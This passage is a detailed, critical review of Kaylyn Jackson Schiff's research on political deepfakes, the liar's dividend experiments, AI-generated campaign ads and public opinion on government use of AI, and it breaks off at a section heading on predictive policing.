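# Kaylyn Jackson Schiff on public opinion about AI policy and political deepfakes

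## Schiff's career, her lab and its record of political deepfakes

Kaylyn Jackson Schiff is a political scientist at Purdue University in Indiana. She studies how citizens deal with government and how new technology changes that. Her research on artificial intelligence, nearly all of it co-authored, covers which fake political images and videos circulate, whether politicians gain by calling true scandals fake (the "liar's dividend"), how citizens judge government use of AI, and what the public and lawmakers want from AI regulation.

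According to her curriculum vitae of February 2024, Schiff earned a degree in public policy at Princeton in 2013, taught for two years at a charter school network in New York City, and then worked on data and assessment for an education organisation in Philadelphia. She completed her doctorate in political science at Emory University in 2022. Her dissertation, *The Digital Citizen*, examined how technology affects public participation and whether governments respond to it. The American Political Science Association gave it the 2023 award for the best dissertation in public administration. With colleagues from Emory, she has also published research on racial bias in police shootings and on whether federal grants of military equipment to local police reduce crime.

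Schiff joined Purdue in 2022 and also held a postdoctoral position at Yale during her first academic year. She was still an assistant professor in November 2025, according to the author's note in *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* (2025), which she co-wrote with Wack, Walker and others.

Also in 2022, she and Daniel Schiff, who works on technology policy in the same department, founded the Governance and Responsible AI Lab (GRAIL). Daniel Schiff said in Purdue University's *GRAIL researchers explore social, political implications of AI as legislation expands* that most academic think tanks concentrated on security, international relations or the technical side of AI, and that the founders wanted to study its social, ethical and political effects. Within about two years the lab had more than 40 faculty, students and affiliates from six universities. With Georgetown University's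 Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), it built AGORA, an archive of national, state and local AI legislation in the United States, which researchers use to compare policies across jurisdictions. The lab also helps run AI SHARE, a database of survey questions about AI, and maintains a collection of political deepfakes.

Much of Schiff's other evidence comes from survey experiments, in which researchers randomly give respondents different versions of a text or video so that they can attribute differences in the answers to the version. Researchers often pre-register these studies, publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data. This makes it harder to search the results afterwards for a comparison that looks impressive by chance.

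They often give the size of an effect in standard deviations, a measure of how much answers vary between people. In an invented example, a thousand people read about a politician's scandal, and a random half of them also read the politician's denial. Everyone rates the politician from 0 to 100. The average rating is 45 among those who read the denial and 40 among the others, and the standard deviation is 25 points, so the denial raised support by 5 points, or 0.2 standard deviations. On a shorter scale with a standard deviation of 1 point, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations would be a fifth of a point. The common unit lets readers compare studies that asked their questions in different ways.

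An experiment of this kind measures how people react to material that researchers chose or made. To learn what material circulates outside the laboratory, someone has to collect it.

### The Political Deepfakes Incidents Database

A deepfake is a video, image or audio recording made or altered with AI so that it appears to show something real. A cheapfake misleads by simpler means, such as cutting, splicing or removing context. GRAIL's Political Deepfakes Incidents Database (PDID) covers both. *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research* (Walker, Schiff and Schiff, 2023) introduced the database as a link between the two fields, each of which could supply something the other had lacked.

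The AI Incident Database, the best-known collection in the field of AI incident tracking, held more than 500 cases by 2023. Incident tracking works well when a system does identifiable damage, but political misinformation rarely does. People see a great deal of content over months, including rebuttals, so no one can attribute a loss of trust in elections to a single video. Misinformation researchers had theories and tools for studying such diffuse effects, but many of their deepfake studies used fakes they had made themselves, in idealised laboratory settings. Walker and colleagues therefore compiled a list of incidents and coded each entry with variables from political science and communication research. The paper won an award from a Northwestern University centre on AI safety. The centre's director, Kristian Hammond, praised it in the university's *Tracking Political Deepfakes* for giving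 policymakers real examples in place of "vague concerns that result in unfocused rules".

The team began collecting political deepfakes in June 2023. They started from news reports of prominent deepfakes and followed the links to further articles and posts, a technique called snowball sampling. An item qualified if it featured or commented on prominent political figures or groups, or on politically important issues and events. The team excluded audio-only fakes and highly incendiary sexual or violent material. The first items came mainly from the United States.

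The search has since become more systematic. According to *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025), analysts now check five major social media platforms every week, using separate Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning accounts so that the platforms' algorithms show them different material. They still follow the news, and they add items from other collections, including those of PolitiFact's fact-checkers and the forensics researcher Hany Farid. An item must come from a politician, include a political figure or concern a politically connected event. Genuine footage that people have called fake also qualifies, so the database could provide cases for research on the liar's dividend.

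Two people then code each item, and a third settles persistent disagreements. The codebook is long. Coders record:

- the file itself, its format, and counts of views, likes and shares;
- who made it, who shared it and whom it targets;
- whether the sharer presented it as real, whether outside experts have checked it, and any visible flaws, such as extra fingers;
- its apparent goal, from satire to reputational damage, and any harm it depicts;
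- any connected event, such as an election or a war, and any real harm that news outlets have reported;
- the policy area, the framing, and who appears as hero or villain.

The record lists the harm a deepfake depicts separately from the harm it causes, because the two can differ. A fake image of a bombing at the Pentagon depicted violence, but its reported harm was a dip in the US stock market. Some other entries require more judgement, and Walker and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what a deepfake was meant to achieve involves subjectivity and inference.

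The founding paper gave no count of items at launch. For a study of detection software, Lin and colleagues extracted every item posted between 2018 and September 2025 that outsiders had verified as fake or genuine, a total of 232 images and 173 videos. The full catalogue is much larger. Between the start of 2025 and spring 2026, the lab added more than 1,000 English-language posts, according to a *Guardian* article cited by Schonauer (2026) in *In Focus*. Some of that growth surely reflects the spread of image and video generators. Some may also come from better searching, since weekly monitoring of five platforms finds more items than following news links does. The rising count is therefore a poor measure of how fast political deepfakes have increased.

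The detection study helps explain why people still do the coding. Lin and colleagues, a Purdue team that included Walker and Daniel Schiff, ran the 405 items through detectors from universities, government and industry. They scored each detector partly by AUC, the chance that it rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine item, so guessing would score 50%. The best academic or government detectors reached about 75% on images and 74% on videos. ChatGPT, running GPT-5, reached 97% and 85%. Yet none of the ten general-purpose AI models they tested was more accurate than labelling every item fake, partly because most of the items are fake. Still, an automatic detector of late 2025 could not have replaced the coders, who also drew on political context. Even the coders faced cases with no clear answer, such as an authentic newscast that reports on a deepfake.

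### Darkfakes, glowfakes, foefakes and fanfakes

In November 2025 Wack, Walker, Alena Birrer, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and J.P. Messina published an account of the database's items from the 2024 US presidential election. They sorted the items by whether the content is realistic and whether it portrays its subject positively or negatively. The table uses their examples from 2025. They reported the 2024 results as percentages, and the item counts are calculated from these.

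| Type | Content | Example | Share of 2024 sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkfake | Realistic, negative | A smear of Zohran Mamdani by Andrew Cuomo's team in the New York mayoral race | 11.6% (8 items) |
| Glowfake | Realistic, positive | Cuomo appearing to do various jobs around New York | 10.1% (7 items) |
| Foefake | Unrealistic, negative | California governor Gavin Newsom's mockery of Donald Trump's ballroom renovation | 34.8% (24 items) |
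| Fanfake | Unrealistic, positive | White House posts of Trump as a Jedi or as Superman | 43.5% (30 items) |

Wack and colleagues stress that the fabricated scandal most people picture when they hear "deepfake" made up only about one item in nine. Hostile items of both kinds came to 46%, so the sample leaned slightly towards flattery. Several fanfakes used P'Nut, a squirrel whose killing by animal control had become a cause against government overreach, to rally support for Trump. Such images can work without being believed, and Wack and colleagues suggest that they persuade through humour and emotional resonance. They add that darkfakes call for detection and quick debunking, while foefakes raise questions about the limits of satire, and that one rule for all deepfakes would treat satirists like hostile foreign actors.

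The distinction is useful, but the percentages deserve more caution. The authors give the sample size as 70, but the published shares fit 69 items. Only eight of these were darkfakes, so even if the 69 were a random draw from everything that circulated, sampling error alone would leave the true share anywhere between roughly 6% and 21%. The authors also found newer tools no more likely than traditional editing to produce darkfakes, and took this as a sign that generative AI may be less useful for deception than people had thought. With eight cases split between old and new tools, the comparison could have missed a large difference.

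Strictly defined, a deepfake appears to show something real, but more than three quarters of the sample (54 items) would not look real to an attentive viewer. The finding that most political deepfakes do not deceive therefore depends in good part on the decision to count unrealistic items, such as pictures of superheroes. Of the 15 realistic items, eight were hostile. Both findings are correct, but a reader who hears only the first may be too reassured.

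### What a collection of noticed fakes can establish

Walker and colleagues hoped that the PDID would help reveal how common political deepfakes are and fill a gap in causal evidence about their effects. It cannot measure prevalence, and it can only supply material for studies of effects. Measuring prevalence requires sampling from a defined set, such as all political posts in a given month, but the PDID includes only items that an analyst, a journalist or a fact-checker has noticed.

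This could bias the share of darkfakes in either direction. Reporters look for alarming cases, which would inflate it. But a darkfake that fools everyone is never recorded as a fake, and one that spreads through private messages may never reach an analyst's feed. Counts of views or shares also don't show whether anyone changed their mind or their vote. The collection is good evidence that certain uses exist, and of who has tried them and what they look like.

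Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues (2026) assembled another collection for *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement*, with 231 deepfakes from May to December 2024, including 24 audio clips. It is only partly independent of the PDID, because the team drew on that database as well as on fact-checkers and news alerts. Trump appeared in 48% of items and Kamala Harris in 34%. Only Republicans were the subject of 52% of items, and only Democrats were the subject of 36%. These counts do not separate praise from attack, so they cannot confirm or refute the shares that Wack and colleagues found.

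Six days in mid-August 2024 account for 149 of the 231 items, nearly two thirds. Postiglione and colleagues connect spikes with approaching campaign events, in this case the Democratic convention. The spike could also come from one popular trend, or from one news story that led collectors to a batch of images. The dataset contains only items that people noticed, so it cannot be used to distinguish between these explanations.

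The deepfakes a search finds depend on its purpose. *Targets, Objectives, and Emerging Tactics of Political Deepfakes* (2024), from the research group at the security company Recorded Future, looked for threats, not material like friendly squirrels. It identified 82 deepfakes of public figures over about a year, and scams were among the common uses.

### AI-generated advertising in the 2026 midterms

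Paid advertising offers a firmer measure, because somebody has to buy the airtime. The Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks US political advertising, began counting ads made or enhanced with AI during the 2026 campaign. By late May it had counted 33 ads and $19.7 million in spending (Wesleyan Media Project, *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, 2026). The total rose to 164 ads and just under $80 million by early September (Wesleyan Media Project, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026), and to 220 ads and at least $137 million by 11 October (Greenwood, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, 2026). The final figure reported after the election was $187 million, more than 3,000 times that of the 2024 cycle (Deck, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, 2026). That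 multiple implies spending of at most about $62,000 in 2024, and this small base is the main reason it is so large.

Identified AI ads accounted for less than 3% of total ad spending, which had passed $7 billion by the end of October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026). The true share is higher by an unknown amount. The project finds AI ads through news reports, disclaimers and its coders' own observations, and its co-director Michael Franz conceded that "we miss less obvious uses of AI".

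Republican candidates and groups sponsored 80% of the ads identified by September, and pro-Democratic sponsors 11%. The share without any AI disclaimer rose from 52% in May to 69% in September. Part of the rise may come from better detection of unlabeled ads, since the project relied more on disclaimers and press reports to find ads in May, when its own coders had barely started.

The content differs from the 2024 picture of mostly harmless fan art. Raw Story's *‘Want some crack?’* (2026), summarising reporting by Axios, described a run of attack ads. The campaign of Pennsylvania Republican Stacy Garrity showed an AI-generated Governor Josh Shapiro admitting that he fast-tracked data centres after receiving $5 million in contributions, which is clearly a darkfake. In Texas, Ken Paxton's Senate campaign showed his opponent James Talarico defacing a Bible with crayon, and a New York ad showed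 a man offering crack to Governor Kathy Hochul outside a police precinct. The journalists chose their examples, and paid ads are a different population from social media posts, so the contrast does not prove that the overall mix has shifted. It does count against the idea that generative AI has little use for realistic attacks, since campaigns and their allies have paid heavily to broadcast them.

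The Talarico ads are also hard to place in the typology. PolitiFact described a separate series, from the group Citizens for Sanity, in which a lifelike Talarico says that Jesus was "a radical feminist". The rendering is realistic, but whether the scene is believable depends on what the viewer already thinks of Talarico. Wack and colleagues' first dimension combines realism and believability, which was easier to do when most unrealistic content looked like a cartoon. Daniel Schiff made a similar point to the *Guardian* in March 2026, quoted in *They feel true*: "We are blending the lines between political cartoons and reality".

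## False claims that a scandal is fake: five experiments

Public awareness that convincing fakes exist can help a politician explain away a real recording. In 2019 the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this effect the liar's dividend and argued that realistic deepfakes would make such lies easier to believe. In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Natália Bueno, a political scientist at Emory University, reported the first experimental evidence on whether politicians benefit from this effect.

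### Two ways to disown a scandal

Schiff and colleagues began by sorting politicians' actual statements into two strategies. In the first, informational uncertainty, the politician says that nobody can tell what is true any more. For example, when images of police violence in Catalonia appeared in 2017, Spain's foreign minister Alfonso Dastis replied that he had seen fake photos dating back to 2012, and urged patience. Citizens who want to get the facts right but now doubt that they can have less reason to think worse of the politician. The team expected this strategy to work best on people in the political middle.

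The second strategy, oppositional rallying, blames opponents and the media and calls on supporters to stand by the politician. Jim Fouts, an American mayor, called tapes of his derogatory remarks about women and Black people "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed they were authentic. He accused his opponents of releasing them to hijack a Martin Luther King Day ceremony. The strategy gives supporters a reason to stay loyal. The team expected it to work best on the politician's own party, and thought that strong opponents might even punish the politician for it.

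They also predicted that claims of fakery would help politicians less against video than against text, because people think video is harder to fake, and that the claims would lower trust in the media.

### One respondent in Study 1

Study 1 surveyed 2,503 American adults in February 2021. It first assigned each respondent, regardless of party, one of four real politicians: the Democrats Jesse Jackson and John Murtha, and the Republicans Tim James and Todd Akin. All four had made offensive or embarrassing remarks, and none was in office or running for office.

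A second random draw determines whether she watches a subtitled clip of Akin's remark, about ten seconds long, or reads a transcript. A third determines whether she sees no response, which represents a politician waiting for the story to fade, or reads one of two rebuttals that the researchers wrote. Williamson quotes both rebuttals in *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability*. In the uncertainty version, the politician blames the amount of misinformation and says "you can't know what's true these days". In the rallying version, he says that his opponents would say anything to hurt him, but "my supporters know who's really on their side".

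Two formats and three responses make six groups of roughly 400 people. Respondents then rate their agreement with eight statements on a five-point scale. Four concern support for Akin (whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to him), two concern belief in the story, and two concern trust in the media. At the end, the researchers tell respondents that Akin never made the rebuttal. The liar's dividend is the difference in average support between people who read a rebuttal and people who saw the same kind of scandal followed by silence.

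The other four studies varied this plan. In all, 15,287 people took part. Effects in the table are in standard deviations.

| Study | Date | Respondents | Scandal | Responses compared | Effect on support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | February 2021 | 2,503 | Text or video | Silence, uncertainty, rallying | Text: uncertainty 0.19, rallying 0.15. Video: no clear gain |
| 2 | April 2021 | 2,518 | Text | Silence, uncertainty, uncertainty with a fact-check; rallying in a second experiment | Uncertainty 0.08 (borderline); rallying also raised support |
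| 3 | October 2021 | 2,996 | Text | Uncertainty, plain denial, apology | Uncertainty 0.10 above apology |
| 4 | November 2022 | 4,432 | Text or video | As in Study 1 | Text: uncertainty 0.24, rallying 0.21. Video: rallying 0.14 |
| 5 | November 2022 | 2,838 | Text | As in Study 1 | Both raised support |

### Gains after written scandals

When a scandal was reported in text, falsely claiming it was fake consistently won politicians more support than staying silent. Across Studies 1, 2, 4 and 5 combined, the gain was 0.17 standard deviations for claims that appealed to uncertainty and 0.21 for claims that rallied supporters. Political psychologists conventionally consider 0.1 a small effect and 0.2 a medium one. Seven of the eight separate tests showed a clear gain. In Study 1, about 44% of people who saw only the written scandal disagreed that they would support the politician, compared with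 32–34% of those who also read a rebuttal.

Careless answering does not explain the dividend, although many respondents paid little attention. In the four studies that recruited through the survey marketplace Lucid, only 37–44% passed both attention checks, but the effects were similar or larger among those who did. Study 4, which used the more attentive Prolific panel (96% passed), found the largest gains from appeals to uncertainty.

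The predictions about whose support would change were less accurate. The two strategies were expected to affect different groups, but they mostly affected the same ones. Rallying raised support by 0.28 among members of the politician's own party, but also by 0.17 among members of the opposing party. Uncertainty was no more effective among independents than among members of the politician's own party.

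The full range of answers in the team's online supplement, *Supporting Material for "The Liar's Dividend"*, shows that the rebuttals affected the two parties differently. In Study 4, the share of the politician's own party who said they would support him rose from 23% after silence to 40% after the uncertainty rebuttal and 36% after the rallying one. In the opposing party, that share rose only from 3% to 6% and 4%, but the share who strongly disagreed fell from 72% to 55% and 59%. Studies 1 and 5 also found that opposition softened, with almost no new supporters across party lines. This softening could still help a politician if angry opponents are likelier to vote or donate against him, but the experiments did not measure that.

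### Belief in the story and trust in the media

If the rebuttals work by making people doubt the scandal, belief in it should fall. It did not clearly fall in Studies 1, 2 and 4. The team suspected that the survey wording was ambiguous, since "I believe the story about the politician" could refer to the scandal or to the politician's version of it. For Study 5, they instead quoted the remark and asked whether the politician "really said" it. The share who believed so was 44% when the politician stayed silent, 36% after the uncertainty rebuttal and 35% after the rallying one.

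This evidence is stronger because the question was better, but it comes from one study, and politicians may not gain support mainly by changing what people believe. In Study 2, 42% of people who accepted the politician's claim said that it had affected their support, compared with 8% of those who did not. Yet accepting the claim was not correlated with belief in the scandal. Some respondents may have been expressing support for the politician without changing their minds about what happened, or may have admired him for fighting back. Researchers who study real reactions also have trouble separating these motives. In *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of online comments in Sudan, coders used a single "distrusting" label for doubts about the footage and doubts about the story around it.

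In the studies that measured trust in the media, people trusted the media no less when a politician called the scandal fake than when the politician stayed silent. Trust had little room to fall, since only 23–33% of people in the comparison groups said they trusted the media. A single rebuttal is also a weak test of whether years of such rebuttals would erode trust.

### Claims against video

Study 1 supported the prediction about video more strongly than the team had expected. Neither rebuttal raised support after a video, and the gap between text and video was statistically significant, but barely, for both strategies (p = 0.048 and 0.041). In Study 4, an exact replication 21 months later, the uncertainty rebuttal again did not raise support after a video, while rallying raised it by 0.14. Although this was the only gain in four tests, it was probably not due to chance. When the team left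 out the question about donating, the effect was 0.15 with a standard error of 0.05, which would remain significant after correcting for the number of tests.

The data cannot show why rallying began to work, because awareness of deepfakes, the political calendar and the survey panel all changed at once. The share of people who had not heard of deepfakes fell from 22% in Study 1 to 8% in Study 4. But greater awareness should have helped the uncertainty rebuttal most, since that rebuttal appeals directly to doubt about evidence, and it became no more effective. Among members of the opposing party, rallying also worked better on people who were less familiar with deepfakes. The timing of Study 4, just after the 2022 midterm elections when party feeling was high, fits these results better than awareness does, and the change of survey panel might too.

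The comparison between text and video also has a problem, because the politician's denials differed. He called the written story false and misleading but said the video was a deepfake, which is a bolder claim because it means somebody went to the trouble of making a fake. Schiff and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gap may come from this difference in wording. To isolate the effect of the medium, an experiment would need to pair both formats with the same vague denial.

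### Does the environment of fakes matter?

So far the team had compared the rebuttals only with silence, which almost any reply might beat. In Study 3 they therefore compared the uncertainty rebuttal with an apology, modelled on a real one by Murtha, and with a plain denial that did not mention misinformation.

The claim of misinformation beat the apology by 0.10 standard deviations (p = 0.012). Its 0.06 advantage over plain denial was not statistically significant (p = 0.167). These results don't establish that mentioning misinformation adds anything to a denial, even though only the claim significantly beat the apology. A rough 95% interval for the direct comparison between claim and denial, calculated from its p-value, runs from −0.03 to 0.15. Mentioning misinformation might therefore add nothing, or almost as much as the whole pooled gain over silence. Williamson describes the claim as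 "marginally more effective" than denial, which is more than the result supports.

Study 3 had no silent group, so it didn't measure how much a plain denial gains over silence. Subtracting the 0.06 from the uncertainty rebuttal's pooled gain of 0.17 gives a very rough estimate of about 0.11. A politician who just says "I didn't do it" could therefore get nearly two thirds of the dividend.

Chesney and Citron argued that lies of this kind should help politicians more in an environment full of fakes. The five experiments varied what the politician said but not the environment. Schiff and colleagues note that plain denials may also work better today than they once did, in which case the comparison in Study 3 would miss the effect of the environment entirely. A study could test for that effect by showing a random half of respondents a news report about realistic deepfakes before the scandal and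 checking whether both kinds of denial then gain more support. The current evidence shows that false claims of misinformation help politicians after scandals reported in text, but it doesn't show that deepfakes are the reason.

### From retired politicians to a campaign

The team chose retired politicians to avoid influencing anyone's vote and used real scandals to avoid creating a new fake. Both choices are reasonable, but they limit how far the results apply to elections. Voters know more about an active candidate and care more about who wins. The team suggests that the dividend could be larger for current leaders, whose allies and friendly outlets would repeat the claim, or smaller, because opinions about them are harder to shift. The scandals were also all offensive remarks, mostly about race, ethnicity or gender, so the results might differ for a scandal such as bribery.

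In the experiments, the rebuttal appeared once, moments after the scandal, with no follow-up questions from a reporter, and respondents gave their answers straight away. The researchers call this a best-case scenario for the politician. In a real campaign, voters may hear both the claim that the scandal is fake and the evidence against that claim many times. Five surveys that each took most people a few minutes can't show which would have the longer-lasting effect.

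The age of the data matters most for video. Respondents in 2021 and 2022 answered before realistic AI video was widely available, and well before the AI-generated ads of the 2026 midterms. Nate Persily of Stanford told Axios in September 2026 that he worried less about AI media duping people than about bad actors dismissing something real as another deepfake (Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*). That is an expert's judgement about video, where Schiff and colleagues found the weakest effects.

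In autumn 2020, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2021), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, asked people to tell real videos from fake ones. Subjects often mistook an authentic video for a deepfake if it showed a politician from their own party in a scandal. The researchers saw partisan motives in these mistakes, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, which puts the sample across two experiments at 5,724. So politicians can deny genuine footage, at least to loyal partisans, which fits the success of rallying in Study 4. But asking people to look for fakes invites suspicion. In Study 1, only a few months later, the accused politician himself suggested that the scandal was fake, and this did not help him.

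More recent work concerns fakes that people take for real. Amacher, Banner and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security*, tested whether synthetic video can shift political opinions in a realistic social media setting. Deepfakes shaped opinion as effectively as authentic content, and voters could not reliably tell whether they had seen one, however familiar they were with the technology (Utah Valley University's *UVU Study Reveals Concerning Information Regarding AI-Generated Content Prior to Utah Elections*). If viewers cannot recognize a deepfake by eye, they will also find it harder to tell when a politician falsely calls a real video a deepfake. But people who miss fakes are not necessarily willing to disbelieve real recordings, since someone who trusts every video would also miss the fakes.

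In a study led by Michael Hameleers of the University of Amsterdam, manipulated clips lowered support for politicians even among viewers who suspected a fake (Petrova 2026). This suggests why disowning a real video may bring little benefit even when people half believe the denial, though the study used fabricated footage and so applies to real scandals only by analogy. If suspicion does not repair a reputation, it won't help innocent politicians either. Schiff and colleagues warned that there might be no "truth-teller's dividend" for people who rebut actual deepfakes. The video test in Study 1 still needs to be repeated with viewers who have seen what current generators can do.

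### Fact-checks and labels

The team tested one remedy, a fact-check, in Study 2. Some respondents read the scandal, then the uncertainty rebuttal, then a short statement from a non-partisan fact-checking organisation that the politician disputed the story but had made the comments as originally reported. Support was 0.08 standard deviations higher with the rebuttal alone than when the politician stayed silent, but 0.01 lower than with silence when the fact-check followed the rebuttal. These results are in the supplement, and the article's conclusion mentions them briefly.

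The supplement concludes that fact-checking can eliminate the dividend. That is plausible, but the gain that fact-checking removed was only borderline significant. Among the studies that report a figure, it was also the smallest gain from the uncertainty rebuttal after a written scandal. A stronger test would use a setting where the dividend is large, such as Study 4, and let the politician respond to the fact-check. People must also see the correction, and fewer than 2% of Study 2's respondents clicked on the links about spotting fake news and deepfakes that the researchers offered at the end.

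GRAIL has also worked on labels, in a project called "Watering Down Watermarks". Christina Walker, who led the paper that introduced the deepfakes database, described the design at Elon University in October 2024 (Elon News Network (2024)). Participants from both parties see randomly selected social media posts, some authentic and some artificial, and answer questions about them. The researchers record where participants click to find out more, and afterwards give them a sheet identifying the authentic posts. The team was then waiting until after the election to run the full experiment. Daniel Schiff's *Curriculum Vitae* lists talks on the project at Caltech in 2024 and at a public policy conference in Seattle in 2025, but no paper, so there are no published findings.

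Evidence from elsewhere gives some reason to expect only modest effects from AI labels. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested them on 1,601 Americans, who read AI-written messages about public policies. Some were told that an expert AI model had written the message, some that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the AI label did not reduce this. A label might matter more for a video of a bribe, which is worthless as evidence if it is fake, whereas a written argument can be good whoever wrote it.

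Labels on fakes would also do little directly against a liar's dividend, where the disputed recording is real. They could help indirectly if every fake carried a reliable label, because a missing label would then be evidence that a recording was real. But most of the AI ads identified in the 2026 campaign have carried no disclaimer, so a missing label is very weak evidence.

### Schiff in public on elections

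In 2024 Kaylyn Schiff discussed the research with Michael Smerconish on CNN. According to Purdue University's summary, *Research on the "Liar's Dividend" Gains Attention*, she explained that politicians can keep voters' support by calling negative stories fake, "exploiting widespread confusion around AI-generated content and misinformation". The quoted words may be the university's rather than hers. The results for written scandals match the claim that politicians can keep support this way, but the role of confusion about AI is a theory that the experiments did not test. She also pointed to fact-checking, which the team tested in one small experiment, and to watermarks, which she described as an emerging effort.

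Schiff gives a fuller account in a Brookings commentary from May, *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno 2024). Much of it is careful. It reports that claims of fakery mostly failed against video, and it offers only "some evidence" that fact-checks work. But it reports that false claims worked better than silence or apology and omits the result for plain denial, although it mentions that some participants read one. A reader would think it proven that liars gain more by claiming misinformation than by simply denying the scandal.

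The commentary also says that the most recent study "does suggest" that false claims of deepfakes might become more effective as awareness of deepfakes grows. This goes beyond the data, because awareness was one of several things that differed between Studies 1 and 4, and the journal article gives it only as one possibility. The forecast could still be right, and three years of better video generators may have made it more likely. But in May 2024 the evidence for it was a single gain after video, from the strategy that relies on party loyalty.

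## How citizens judge government use of AI: experiments on public services and policing

Schiff has also used survey experiments to study how Americans react when government agencies use AI to help make decisions about people. In one experiment, the researchers varied what was wrong with the system, and in another they varied which agency used it and on whom.

### Bias, secrecy and the loss of human contact

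By 2020, American agencies were using hundreds of automated decision systems, which give officials predictions or recommendations in fields from housing to immigration. These systems are usually justified on grounds of efficiency. *Assessing public value failure in government adoption of artificial intelligence* (2021), by Schiff, Schiff and Pierson, examines which other values their use might put at risk. It builds on the work of the public administration scholar Barry Bozeman, who set out the idea of public value failure in 2002. Such a failure occurs when a public service does not uphold a value that citizens expect of it, even if the service is quick and cheap. Earlier researchers had mostly compiled lists of these values, which could not show how much each one mattered to the public.

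The team tested fairness, transparency and human responsiveness because scholars, journalists and AI ethics documents had often described these as under threat. In the experiment, a system is unfair if its bias could harm vulnerable groups. It lacks transparency if even the officials who rely on its recommendations cannot see how it produces them. It lacks human responsiveness if people lose contact with an official who could show empathy or bend a rule. Indiana had this last problem when electronic systems replaced much of the face-to-face contact for welfare applicants, a change that contributed to a $437 million lawsuit in 2010.

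In June 2019 the team surveyed 1,460 American adults through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each respondent read one of two scenarios, both modelled on real systems. In one, a local health and human services department uses an algorithm to estimate a child's risk of abuse or neglect, as Allegheny County in Pennsylvania does. In the other, a local court uses an algorithm to estimate whether a detainee will miss trial, and the estimate helps the court decide who can go home without bail. The scenario then described one of the three failures or, in the control condition, none, which made eight groups of about 180 people.

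In the child welfare scenario, respondents read that the department relies on an algorithm to guide its interventions. One group also read that the algorithm is biased, in wording that follows press coverage of such systems, while the control group did not. Both groups then used a slider from −10 to 10 to rate how the algorithm would affect the quality of government services. Across the survey's two scenarios, people who read about bias gave ratings averaging 1.58 points lower than the control group's, a difference of 0.31 standard deviations.

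The table gives the changes on all three sliders, in points, compared with the control group.

| Failure | Feelings about the government's use of the algorithm | Trust in its decisions | Expected quality of services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | −1.50 | −1.33 | −1.58 |
| Lack of transparency | −1.09 | −0.84 | −1.05 |
| Lack of human responsiveness | −0.78 | −0.41 (not significant) | −0.73 (not significant) |

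Schiff and colleagues conclude that the public ranks fairness first, transparency second and human responsiveness third, but their data support only part of this ranking. Because the groups were of similar size, the margin of error for comparing two failures is about the same as for comparing either with the control group, roughly 0.75 points. Bias lowered ratings by 0.72 to 0.92 points more than lack of human responsiveness did, which is convincing on two of the three sliders. It lowered them by only about half a point more than lack of transparency did, and chance could explain that difference. The team also put the effect of lack of transparency at about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is somewhat high, since the significant effects ranged from 0.16 to 0.21 standard deviations.

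A fourth question was whether respondents expected the system to affect them personally. People who read about bias expected this slightly less than the control group did, perhaps because they did not consider themselves vulnerable. They still judged the system more harshly, which suggests they were not thinking only of their own interests.

The team had predicted that failures would bother people more when they affected children rather than detainees, and that conservatives would mind failures in the court scenario less than liberals would. Neither difference appeared. The article's claim that the results "transcend both policy context and political ideology" is too strong, because splitting the sample leaves small groups, and the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between them.

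According to the abstract, the failures also harm "citizens' evaluations of government", but the sliders measured only opinions of the algorithm and the government's use of it. Someone could find a biased child welfare algorithm appalling and still trust the county as much as before. No scenario included a human decision-maker for comparison. A biased caseworker might have provoked the same reaction, so the experiment does not show that people would rather have a person decide.

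### Sheriffs, the FBI and predictive policing

*Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government* looked at the agency using AI, whereas most earlier research on public attitudes to government AI had looked at features of the technology, such as its accuracy or transparency. Schiff, Schiff, Ian Adams, Joshua McCrain and Scott Mourtgos published the article online in 2023 and in print in 2025. The polling organisation Data for Progress surveyed 4,198 people for it between November 2021 and January 2022, and the team weighted the answers to match likely American voters.

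Every respondent imagined a law enforcement agency that was considering an AI tool. Three details varied at random:

- The agency was either the local sheriff's office or the FBI.
- The tool either predicted where crime was likely to occur, so that the agency could send officers there (predictive policing), or reviewed cases for signs of misconduct by officers.
- Half of the scenarios added that the agency "doesn't currently have enough resources and in-house expertise to fully use" the tool but hoped to in the future. The other half did not mention capacity.

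All eight versions also included a warning from researchers and non-profit groups that such systems may make errors and violate privacy without reducing crime. Respondents then answered four questions on five-point scales: whether they supported the plan, trusted the agency to use the tool responsibly, and would pay more tax or share personal data to help it.

The choice of agency mattered most. Trust was 0.27 points (0.24 standard deviations) higher for the sheriff than for the FBI. Willingness to pay tax was 0.12 standard deviations higher for the sheriff, and willingness to share data was 0.09 higher. About 42% of people who read about the FBI strongly opposed giving it tax money and their data, compared with 35% of those who read about the sheriff. Support for the plan was only slightly higher for the sheriff (2.84) than for the FBI (2.76), a borderline significant difference (p = 0.066).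 Schiff and colleagues write that the public is "far more favorable" to local use. That fits the result for trust but not the one for support, which was slightly below the midpoint of 3 for both agencies.

The preference for the sheriff came largely from Republicans, although the team had expected people to trust officials who know their community. Republicans trusted the sheriff 0.64 points more than the FBI, and strong Republicans 0.58 points more, while strong Democrats trusted the sheriff slightly less (0.09 points). Most American sheriffs are Republicans, and sheriffs differ from the FBI in many ways besides distance. Comparing a city's police chief with the FBI's office in the same city would better test whether closeness matters.

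### Why did Democrats support predictive policing more?

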